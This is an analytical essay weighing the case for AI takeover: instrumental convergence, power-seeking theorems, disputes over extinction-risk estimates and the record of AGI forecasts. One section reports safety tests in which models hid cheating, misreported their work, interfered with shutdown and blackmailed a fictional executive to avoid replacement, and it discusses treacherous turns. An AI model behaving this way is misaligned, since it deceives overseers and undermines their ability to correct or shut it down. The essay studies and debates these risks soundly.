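The lottery and the ice cube are easy to predict because almost any set of details leads to the same result. People have good reason to believe this, since anyone can calculate a lottery's odds and ice has melted in every glass of hot water that anyone has watched. Nobody has watched a superhuman AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument that almost every path leads to disaster. It has three main premises: capable AI systems will pursue goals, most goals make resources and survival useful, and training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intended.

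**Pursuing goals.** In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts when it meets obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program wants to win in this sense, and companies train AI agents to keep working until they finish a task. So we can expect goal-directed behaviour during a task without a theory of intelligence. A takeover would probably require longer-lasting goals shared by many copies of a system. Whether training produces such goals depends on how these systems work inside.

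Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims, such as survival and gaining resources. It comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom. Bostrom (2012) combined it with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no need to fear death, but it can't fetch the coffee if a truck destroys it. In *Instrumental Convergence*, they add that a superhuman AI would want to stop people from building a rival that might force it to share resources or even destroy it.

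This reasoning makes it possible to predict what a system will do without knowing its goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of someone who finds a superconducting cable built by aliens. The finder can't tell what the aliens' ultimate goals were, but can see that carrying energy efficiently would have helped with a huge range of goals. Omohundro (2008) applied similar reasoning to attempts to stop an AI from improving itself. Even if its designers made it feel revulsion at changing its own code, improvements would still help it reach its goals, so it might build another system to get the same benefits.

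Of the three premises, this one requires the least knowledge of minds, because it is mainly about planning and applies to companies and governments as well as machines. But an AI system could find that it would lose more than it gained by seizing control, or it could have goals that rule it out. Similarly, money is useful to almost everyone, but most people never rob a bank, because they might get caught, honest work is often easier, and they care about other things too.

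Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they note that evolution gave people desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as a taste for hot meals, rather than a desire to spread their genes. Once people were clever enough, they invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up with the wrong targets in a similar way.

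This premise depends most on how particular minds develop. Evolution could not inspect people's desires or correct them, while developers can test a model thousands of times during training and change it when it misbehaves. But developers can correct only what they notice, and a model could behave well in tests for reasons they did not intend. General facts about optimisation don't show how far a trained system's goals will be from the intended ones. Finding out requires either a theory of how training shapes goals or a great deal of experimental evidence.

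Even if all three premises are true, AI might not take over. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book does not settle: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. For example, weaker systems might fail in obvious ways first and lead governments to intervene.

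### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the early arguments for instrumental convergence as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to put them into mathematics. The best-known result came in 2021, when Alexander Turner and colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

For example, suppose an AI agent must choose whether to let people switch it off. If it lets them, there is one possible ending. If it stays on, it can choose any of three others. A goal here is a ranking of the four endings, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible goals. The switched-off ending ranks first in six of them, so an agent that always gets its top-ranked ending will stay on under the other 18, or 75%. If staying on gives it a choice of 99 endings instead of three, the share rises to 99%.

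Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version. They defined power as an agent's ability to do well, on average, across many possible goals. In environments with a suitable symmetry, where one choice offers everything another does and more, the best choice for most goals is the one that leaves more possibilities open. The theorems apply to an agent that always makes the best choice for its goal in an environment with finitely many states. The clearest results also require the agent to care about the distant future almost as much as the present.

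In these theorems, "most goals" means most of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the outcomes, with each way counted equally. A company training an AI chooses the rewards for a purpose, not at random. If it trains an agent to prefer switching off when asked, and the training works, the agent has one of the six exceptional goals in the example. A trained network may also not be trying to maximise its reward. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision-makers that do not choose perfectly, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. Their result still does not show which goals training will produce, and Turner has since warned against using the theorems as evidence about real AI systems.

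The theorems therefore support the premise that resources and survival are useful for most goals, but they can't rule out that training produces one of the exceptions. Their definition of seeking power is also much broader than takeover and includes keeping savings for an emergency.

### Can anyone put a probability on takeover?

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three possible bases for an estimate: past cases, theory and people's judgement. AI has never caused extinction, so the risk can't be estimated from past cases, the way insurers estimate the risk of car accidents. There is also no well-tested theory like the one physicists use to calculate the risk from an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people's judgement was no better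 than guessing on this question, even when those people had done well on others.

The Brier score shows why a record of good judgement would be so hard to establish here. If extinction from AI hasn't happened by 2100, a superforecaster who gave it 0.38% will score 0.00001 and an expert who gave it 3% will score 0.0009. Both scores are almost perfect, although one estimate was about eight times the other. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters could show their skill on hundreds of similar questions, but no similar questions have known answers.

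*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could prove wrong and instead rely on the comparison with evolution. This is a fair criticism of their claim about goals, which they support mainly by analogy, but it is less fair when applied to everyone who worries about AI. In the 2023 project, the worried participants said they would become less worried if, by 2030, testers had not found AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

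A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that not knowing the risk is no reason to assume it is low. If no sound method produces an estimate of 20%, none produces 0.12% either, and people still have to decide whether to build advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in If Anyone Builds It that a superhuman AI could kill everyone even if nobody could ever understand it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that not understanding something doesn't make it safe, but it doesn't make disaster likely either. Someone who knows nothing about a new lottery can't assume that its tickets usually lose. To show that disaster is probable, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that only a small share of the goals an AI might end up with are safe for people, and whether that is true depends on what training does.

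Narayanan and Kapoor objected to governments imposing burdensome restrictions based on a risk estimate that reasonable people could reject. They did not claim the risk was zero, but preferred policies that would help even if it turned out to be negligible. People may also agree about what to do while disagreeing about the size of the risk. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% risk of mass death as for a 25% risk. When Hadshar and colleagues asked the two groups in the 2022 tournament how to divide extra money or researchers among the dangers facing humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

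### Is intelligence one thing?

Some critics reject the idea of a machine more intelligent than people. In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Müller and Bostrom also wrote, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, that it was unclear whether intelligence can be measured or compared on a single dimension. Partly for that reason, they defined HLMI by the work a machine can do.

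The uneven abilities of current AI systems support Kelly's argument. These systems have solved famous mathematical problems but still lack good long-term memory, and nobody could have predicted both from a single measure of intelligence. This is a good objection to any forecast that uses such a measure to predict AI's power.

The argument about takeover doesn't depend on that scale. People control what happens to dogs and chimpanzees without being better than them at everything. Dogs have a far better sense of smell, and chimpanzees are stronger for their size. A takeover would require particular abilities, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research. But an AI might be far better than people at all of these and still fail because it lacked something else. Some sceptics in the 2023 project thought an AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that people would still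 be needed for a long list of remaining tasks.

### What the safety tests found

In 2025 and 2026, companies and outside testers looked for early signs of the behaviour these arguments predict. They often put models in invented situations where cheating or lying would help finish a task, or where a manager was about to replace the model. Some models cheated and hid it, gave false accounts of what they had done, or interfered with attempts to shut them down. In one widely reported set of tests, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive. Results varied greatly between models and with the details of the situation. Further training made this behaviour rarer but did not end it, and some models appeared to recognise that they were being tested.

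People worried about takeover see these results as support for two of their premises. The models had goals their developers did not intend, or at least acted as if they did, and some tried to avoid replacement because it would stop them from finishing their work. This group gives good results less weight than bad ones, because a system might seem to share its developers' aims during training and show different priorities only once it is in use and powerful enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this possibility a treacherous turn.

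In a 2025 paper, "Lessons from a Chimp", the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued that much research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, lacks a theory of what scheming is. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported impressive conversations, but later analysis suggested that one chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues thought AI researchers were making similar mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, describing models in human terms and often leaving out proper control conditions.

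Grey and Segerie's definition of deception shows why a theory matters here. They count a model as deceptive when its output doesn't match what its internal representations suggest. A tester who sees only the output can't apply this definition, so they can't tell whether a false answer is a deliberate lie, an ordinary mistake or an imitation of the many stories about rogue machines in the training data.

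The usual reply is that the cause of the behaviour makes no difference to the victim. If an AI agent deletes a company's files because it is imitating a character in a novel, the files are still gone. That is a good reason to take the tests seriously as evidence of present dangers. But predicting a takeover requires knowing whether the behaviour will continue in new situations, which depends on its cause.

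Control conditions can provide some of this evidence without a complete theory of intelligence. Testers can keep the fictional executive and the opportunity for blackmail but remove the plan to replace the model. If the model still blackmails the executive as often, it probably wasn't doing so to avoid being replaced. Testers can also keep the plan but swap the dramatic story for dull office records. If the blackmail then stops, imitation becomes a better explanation. If the model instead finds new ways to avoid replacement in many unrelated settings, the argument from instrumental convergence becomes much harder to dismiss.

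## What does a record of missed dates say about a forecast made today?

Since the 1950s, researchers and company leaders have predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon, and the dates they gave have passed without it. Many people conclude that today's predictions of near-term AGI are probably wrong too.

The best version of this argument is based on the reasons the old forecasts failed. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it and write about it. Companies need investors, and almost everyone underestimates difficulties they have not met yet. All of this leads people to give near dates whether or not AGI is near. If that is still true, a near date from a company leader in 2026 is weak evidence that AGI is near.

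The unreliability of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon is not evidence that it is far off. If these forecasts carry no information, a listener should ignore them and look at other evidence, which might point to 2030 or to 2100. To conclude that AGI is distant, the sceptic has to show that forecasts like today's usually turn out too early.

### Which past forecasts resemble today's?

The answer depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed were too early, though only the earliest predicted dates have passed so far. Company leaders' dated promises were also mostly too early. But most of the large errors since 2021 in forecasts of what AI could do on a computer were underestimates, and someone who judges by those will expect AGI sooner than today's forecasters do. Nobody has a rule for choosing between these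 classes, so the choice often determines the conclusion in advance.

We can also choose by asking whether forecasters then and now had the same kind of evidence. The histories Muehlhauser read give two reasons for the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s: some researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought, and some expected to learn how people think within a few years. Moravec later wrote that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, a goal Moravec said had been plausible at the time.

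These researchers had small programs and a guess about what the programs' success meant. Forecasters today can measure how well AI does on thousands of tasks, including paid work, and how fast it is improving. That is much better evidence, but people still generalise from programming and mathematics as the founders did from chess. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of areas may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

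The number of failed forecasts also makes the record look like stronger evidence than it is. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from repeated trials, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). For the 15 failed forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala found, that is 1/17, or about 6%. If the forecasters had borrowed so much from each other that their forecasts amounted to three independent ones, it would be 1/5, or 20%.

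Even that wrongly treats the forecasts as separate trials. All 15 failed for the same reason, which is that AGI had not arrived by 2012. Someone who already knows this can learn something about the forecasters from the predictions of 1978 and 1994, but nothing more about when AGI will arrive.

Agreement among today's forecasters has the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it independently. Elsewhere they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same errors. The warning seems more accurate, since people who bet on AGI also read the surveys and the models.

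### What a miss does to the remaining dates

Suppose that in 1988 someone gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2010, 25% between 2010 and 2030, 25% between 2030 and 2060, and 25% later or never. When 2010 passes without AGI, the three remaining chances have to add up to 100%, so each rises to a third. The miss makes arrival between 2010 and 2030 more likely than it seemed in 1988, but it also moves the median from 2030 to about 2045.

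The miss should also reduce trust in the method that produced the forecast, and the same example can include this effect. Suppose the forecaster relied on a method, such as projecting computing power, and thought it had a 50% chance of being sound.

| Period | If the method is sound | If it is not | Combined forecast in 1988 | After 2010 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
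| 2010 to 2030 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| 2030 to 2060 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 33% |
| Later or never | 10% | 40% | 25% | 33% |

If the method is sound, there was a 60% chance that 2010 would pass without AGI. If it is not, the chance was 90%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method is sound becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

Trust in the method falls from 50% to 40%. The chance of AGI between 2010 and 2030 is then

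0.40 × (40/60) + 0.60 × (10/90) = 0.33

If trust had stayed at 50%, the chance for that period would have risen from 25% to 39%. The loss of trust makes the rise smaller, but the chance still ends up above 25%.

The result is different for a method with a bolder forecast. The next table changes only that forecast. It keeps the 50% starting trust in the method and the 10% chance of AGI in each of the first two periods if the method is unsound.

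| Method's chance before 2010 | Method's chance for 2010 to 2030 | Chance of AGI in the next two decades, seen from 1988 | Same chance, seen from 2010 | Trust left in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 56% | 34% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 16% | 45% | 24% | 18% |

In the middle row the two effects cancel out, and AGI looks as close in 2010 as it did in 1988. In the bottom row the loss of trust is the larger effect, because a missed date is much stronger evidence against a method that gave 80% than against one that gave 40%. Forecasts by founders who were confident of success within twenty years therefore deserve a larger discount than those by Moravec or Vinge, who spread their dates over decades.

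Even in the bottom row, the chance of arrival between 2010 and 2030 rises from 13% to 24%. Learning only that AGI did not arrive before 2010 raises the probability of arrival in every later period by the same factor. Someone who thinks arrival between 2010 and 2030 became less likely must be using other evidence, such as a lack of progress in the laboratory.

The example also shows that what happened to forecasts from the 1960s matters far less now than disagreement about how strongly today's AI abilities point to AGI before 2030. If the forecaster spread the second period's probability evenly, most of it will be gone by the start of 2027, leaving about a 7% chance of AGI before 2030. Anyone who gives a much higher figure today has to base it on what AI systems can do. If today's abilities are ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives before 2030 as in one where it doesn't, the 7%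 becomes 43%. If they are only twice as likely, it becomes 13%.

### Judging a forecaster by old mistakes

People who can't assess an argument themselves may look at the record of the person making it. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun to write that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many people were accepting this because it came from Yudkowsky.

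| Date | Yudkowsky's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction the likely result | Did not arrive |
| 2001 | His own small team would build AI that surpasses people, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Did not happen |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would make a breakthrough, and their AI would rapidly improve itself | Not strictly settled, but progress has taken enormous computing power |

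The 2008 forecast comes from a long debate with Robin Hanson, who thought computing power and data would matter more than a few insights. Garfinkel judges that later progress fits Hanson's view better, although Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that failed. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky treated several early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps. He concludes that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time.

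Garfinkel admits that he picked bad forecasts on purpose and that the record would look better in a full review. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who works out new ideas. Many people have clean records only because they never made a large claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but preferred to correct for this and then take his views seriously. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of something that other researchers think 10% likely. Ngo might halve the 90% and give the result 30% of the weight:

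0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

The answer is about twice the other researchers' 10%, which Ngo thought would rarely change a decision about funding in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought the numbers mattered a great deal. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If the chance is that high, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the chance is below 50%. Garfinkel similarly distinguished being an unusually original thinker from giving accurate probabilities. After the discussion, he wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

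Garfinkel has the stronger argument about dates. Someone can identify the right problem decades before others and still have no idea when it will arrive. But a few forecasts chosen because they were wrong can't show how often a person is wrong. A fair record would also include Yudkowsky's 2021 critique of Bio Anchors, because most forecasters have since moved towards his dates.

### Who has the worse record?

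In 2026 Marcus wrote that the forecasts of people who warn that AGI is near had been "widely off the mark" and had helped to bring about what those people feared. He thinks the warnings gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the American government that the technology was vital, which made officials determined to control it. He also worries about "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". Like the people he criticises, Marcus wants society to prepare, and he says that even ten or twenty years would not be long.

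His verdict on the forecasts is premature, because neither the 2027 date in *AI 2027* nor Amodei's date for a "country of geniuses" has arrived. The claim about publicity is plausible but hard to test, because companies also advertised themselves and released products that people wanted to pay for. Governments would probably have noticed AI even without the warnings.

Others argue that the sceptics have been further off. They can point to Marcus's own dismissal of Schmidt's mathematics forecast, and to the superforecasters' low odds on an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Sceptics can answer that driverless cars have taken longer than predicted, and that jobs and economic growth have barely changed. Both sides have many examples, but when they answered the same questions about 2025, people who expected HLMI early and people who expected it later were about equally accurate.

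Sceptics can also build up a misleadingly good record. Someone who had predicted every year since 1960 that AGI would not arrive within ten years would be right in all 57 forecasts whose ten years are up by the end of 2026. If AGI then arrived in 2035, their forecasts from the ten years before it would all be wrong, and those were the ones people most needed to be right. A long run of correct denials is therefore weak evidence that the next one is correct.

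### From next year's score to the year of AGI

Short-term questions might provide a better record, because they resolve often enough to show skill. But someone who is good at these may be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has data showing whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for AGI.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell close to chance by five years out. But he asked about events such as wars and elections, which can depend on a few people's decisions. The software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed Tetlock's work alongside many technology predictions, thinks it is easier to judge whether a technical trend will continue. For example, it was much easier to guess in 1980 that computers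 would keep getting smaller and faster than it was to foresee the Arab Spring decades later.

Suppose a forecaster expects some measure of AI to triple every year, and it grows 2.5-fold instead. After one year the forecast is 20% too high, and after ten years it is about six times the actual level. Yet the measure reaches 1,000 times its starting level only about 15 months later than forecast, after 7.5 years instead of 6.3. Someone who has shown skill at estimating growth rates can therefore also estimate fairly well when a trend will reach a given level.

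Skill at predicting benchmark scores doesn't help a forecaster decide which score amounts to AGI. A forecaster might predict scores accurately for a decade without ever making that judgement, so no short-term result will have tested it. This is why people with equally good short-term records can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Their records are a good reason to trust their predictions of AI's scores in 2028, but a much weaker reason to trust their judgement of whether those scores amount to AGI.

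### How other long-range forecasts turned out

Success in long-range forecasting of other technologies would be some reason to take AGI dates seriously. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky looked for people who had made predictions decades ahead but were not famous for being right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research group Arb searched 475 of their non-fiction works, about a third of what they had written, and graded hundreds of predictions. Karnofsky concentrated on those made at least thirty years ahead.

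Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and added a few with good reputations for comparison.

| Forecaster | Grader | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | Arb | About 50% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb | About 50% |
| Robert Heinlein | Arb | About 35% |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | 3% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Luu | 50% |
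| Bryan Caplan, economist | Caplan, cited by Luu | 100% (23 of 23 bets) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky with some correct predictions that were detailed and not obvious at the time. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was poor. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be seeking a cure for the common cold, and in another that the cold would be conquered along with cancer and tooth decay. Karnofsky considered the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. Researchers who forecast advanced AI have spent thousands of hours on the evidence and trained themselves to give calibrated probabilities, so he expects them to do better than novelists who were mostly guessing.

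Luu thinks Karnofsky graded too generously. Arb had put near misses in the same category as ambiguous predictions, and Karnofsky left that category out of his totals. Luu would have counted near misses as wrong. Arb also marked some very vague statements as right, including a series of questions from Asimov about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. Luu would not have counted those questions as a prediction.

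Kurzweil's grades vary widely with the grader. He gave himself 86% for his 2009 predictions, Armstrong's volunteers gave the same year's predictions 42%, and Luu gave a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions 7%. Luu also noticed that the volunteers who graded the 2019 predictions for Armstrong had skipped statements, so the share of "true" votes is not the share of true predictions. By average rating, 3 of the 105 statements come out as "true" and 32 as "false", with the rest in between.

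Both men's comparisons have weaknesses. Luu chose the accurate forecasters from memory, which favours people who were lucky enough to be remembered. Caplan bets mostly against claims he considers unrealistic, so he would never identify a big change early. Still, Luu's explanation of why the futurists did worse is convincing. They applied one favourite idea, often exponential growth, to fields they barely understood. Yegge and the Microsoft leaders of the 1990s knew their industry in detail and studied their own mistakes.

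Luu doubts that Bio Anchors belongs with the careful forecasts. Changing only its assumption about the price of computing could move the probability of transformative AI from 34% to 88%, and Luu thinks someone without deep knowledge of chips more or less guessed that assumption. Luu is right to worry that one poorly supported number could change the result so much. But the forecasts of chip prices turned out to be close. The model's estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong, which made its date too late. So a model's weakness is a reason to distrust its date, but doesn't show whether the date is too early or too late.

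More systematic studies are a little more encouraging. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, graded forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and other military systems in 2020. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. However, armed forces decide which weapons to pay for, so forecasts about weapons partly reflect their plans, and a new missile is easier to recognise than AGI.

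Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a technology forecast affect its accuracy, and found that only the method and the time horizon did. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Wrong dates were as likely to be too late as too early. *Futurism’s Track Record* agrees that futurists have been better at predicting what will be possible than when, but describes their dates as often too early. That is one reader's impression of many old predictions, so the result measured by Fye and colleagues deserves more weight.

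If AGI is like other technologies, experts are more likely to be right that it will arrive than about when, and it could come earlier or later than they predict. This conclusion is tentative, because Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts, partly because they were often too vague to grade.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

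AI forecasts may affect when AGI arrives. The best-known precedent for a forecast influencing its own outcome is Moore's law. By 1994 the American chip industry was using it as the baseline for its shared plans, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Luu recalls that companies raced to beat the industry's published targets and for a while improved chips faster than Moore's law predicted. The shared forecast sped up progress but did not remove the physical limits, and engineers knew at the time that the faster pace could not last.

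Forecasts that AGI is near could work the same way. They attract investors and researchers, who make faster progress possible, and that progress makes the forecasts look more reasonable. Sarma and colleagues rate investment as a robust sign that the industry expects progress soon. But if the forecasts helped attract that investment, it is not independent evidence that they are right.

A pessimistic forecast can also help make itself come true. After the gloomy Lighthill report, British AI researchers lost funding and so had less chance of proving it wrong. An optimistic forecast can fail for lack of money too, as Moravec's first one did when nobody paid for the computers it required.

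A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If governments respond to forecasts of AGI in 2027 by limiting how fast companies develop it, 2027 may pass without AGI, and a list of failed predictions might then include those forecasts. That would be unfair to any forecaster who gave the date on the condition that nobody slowed development.
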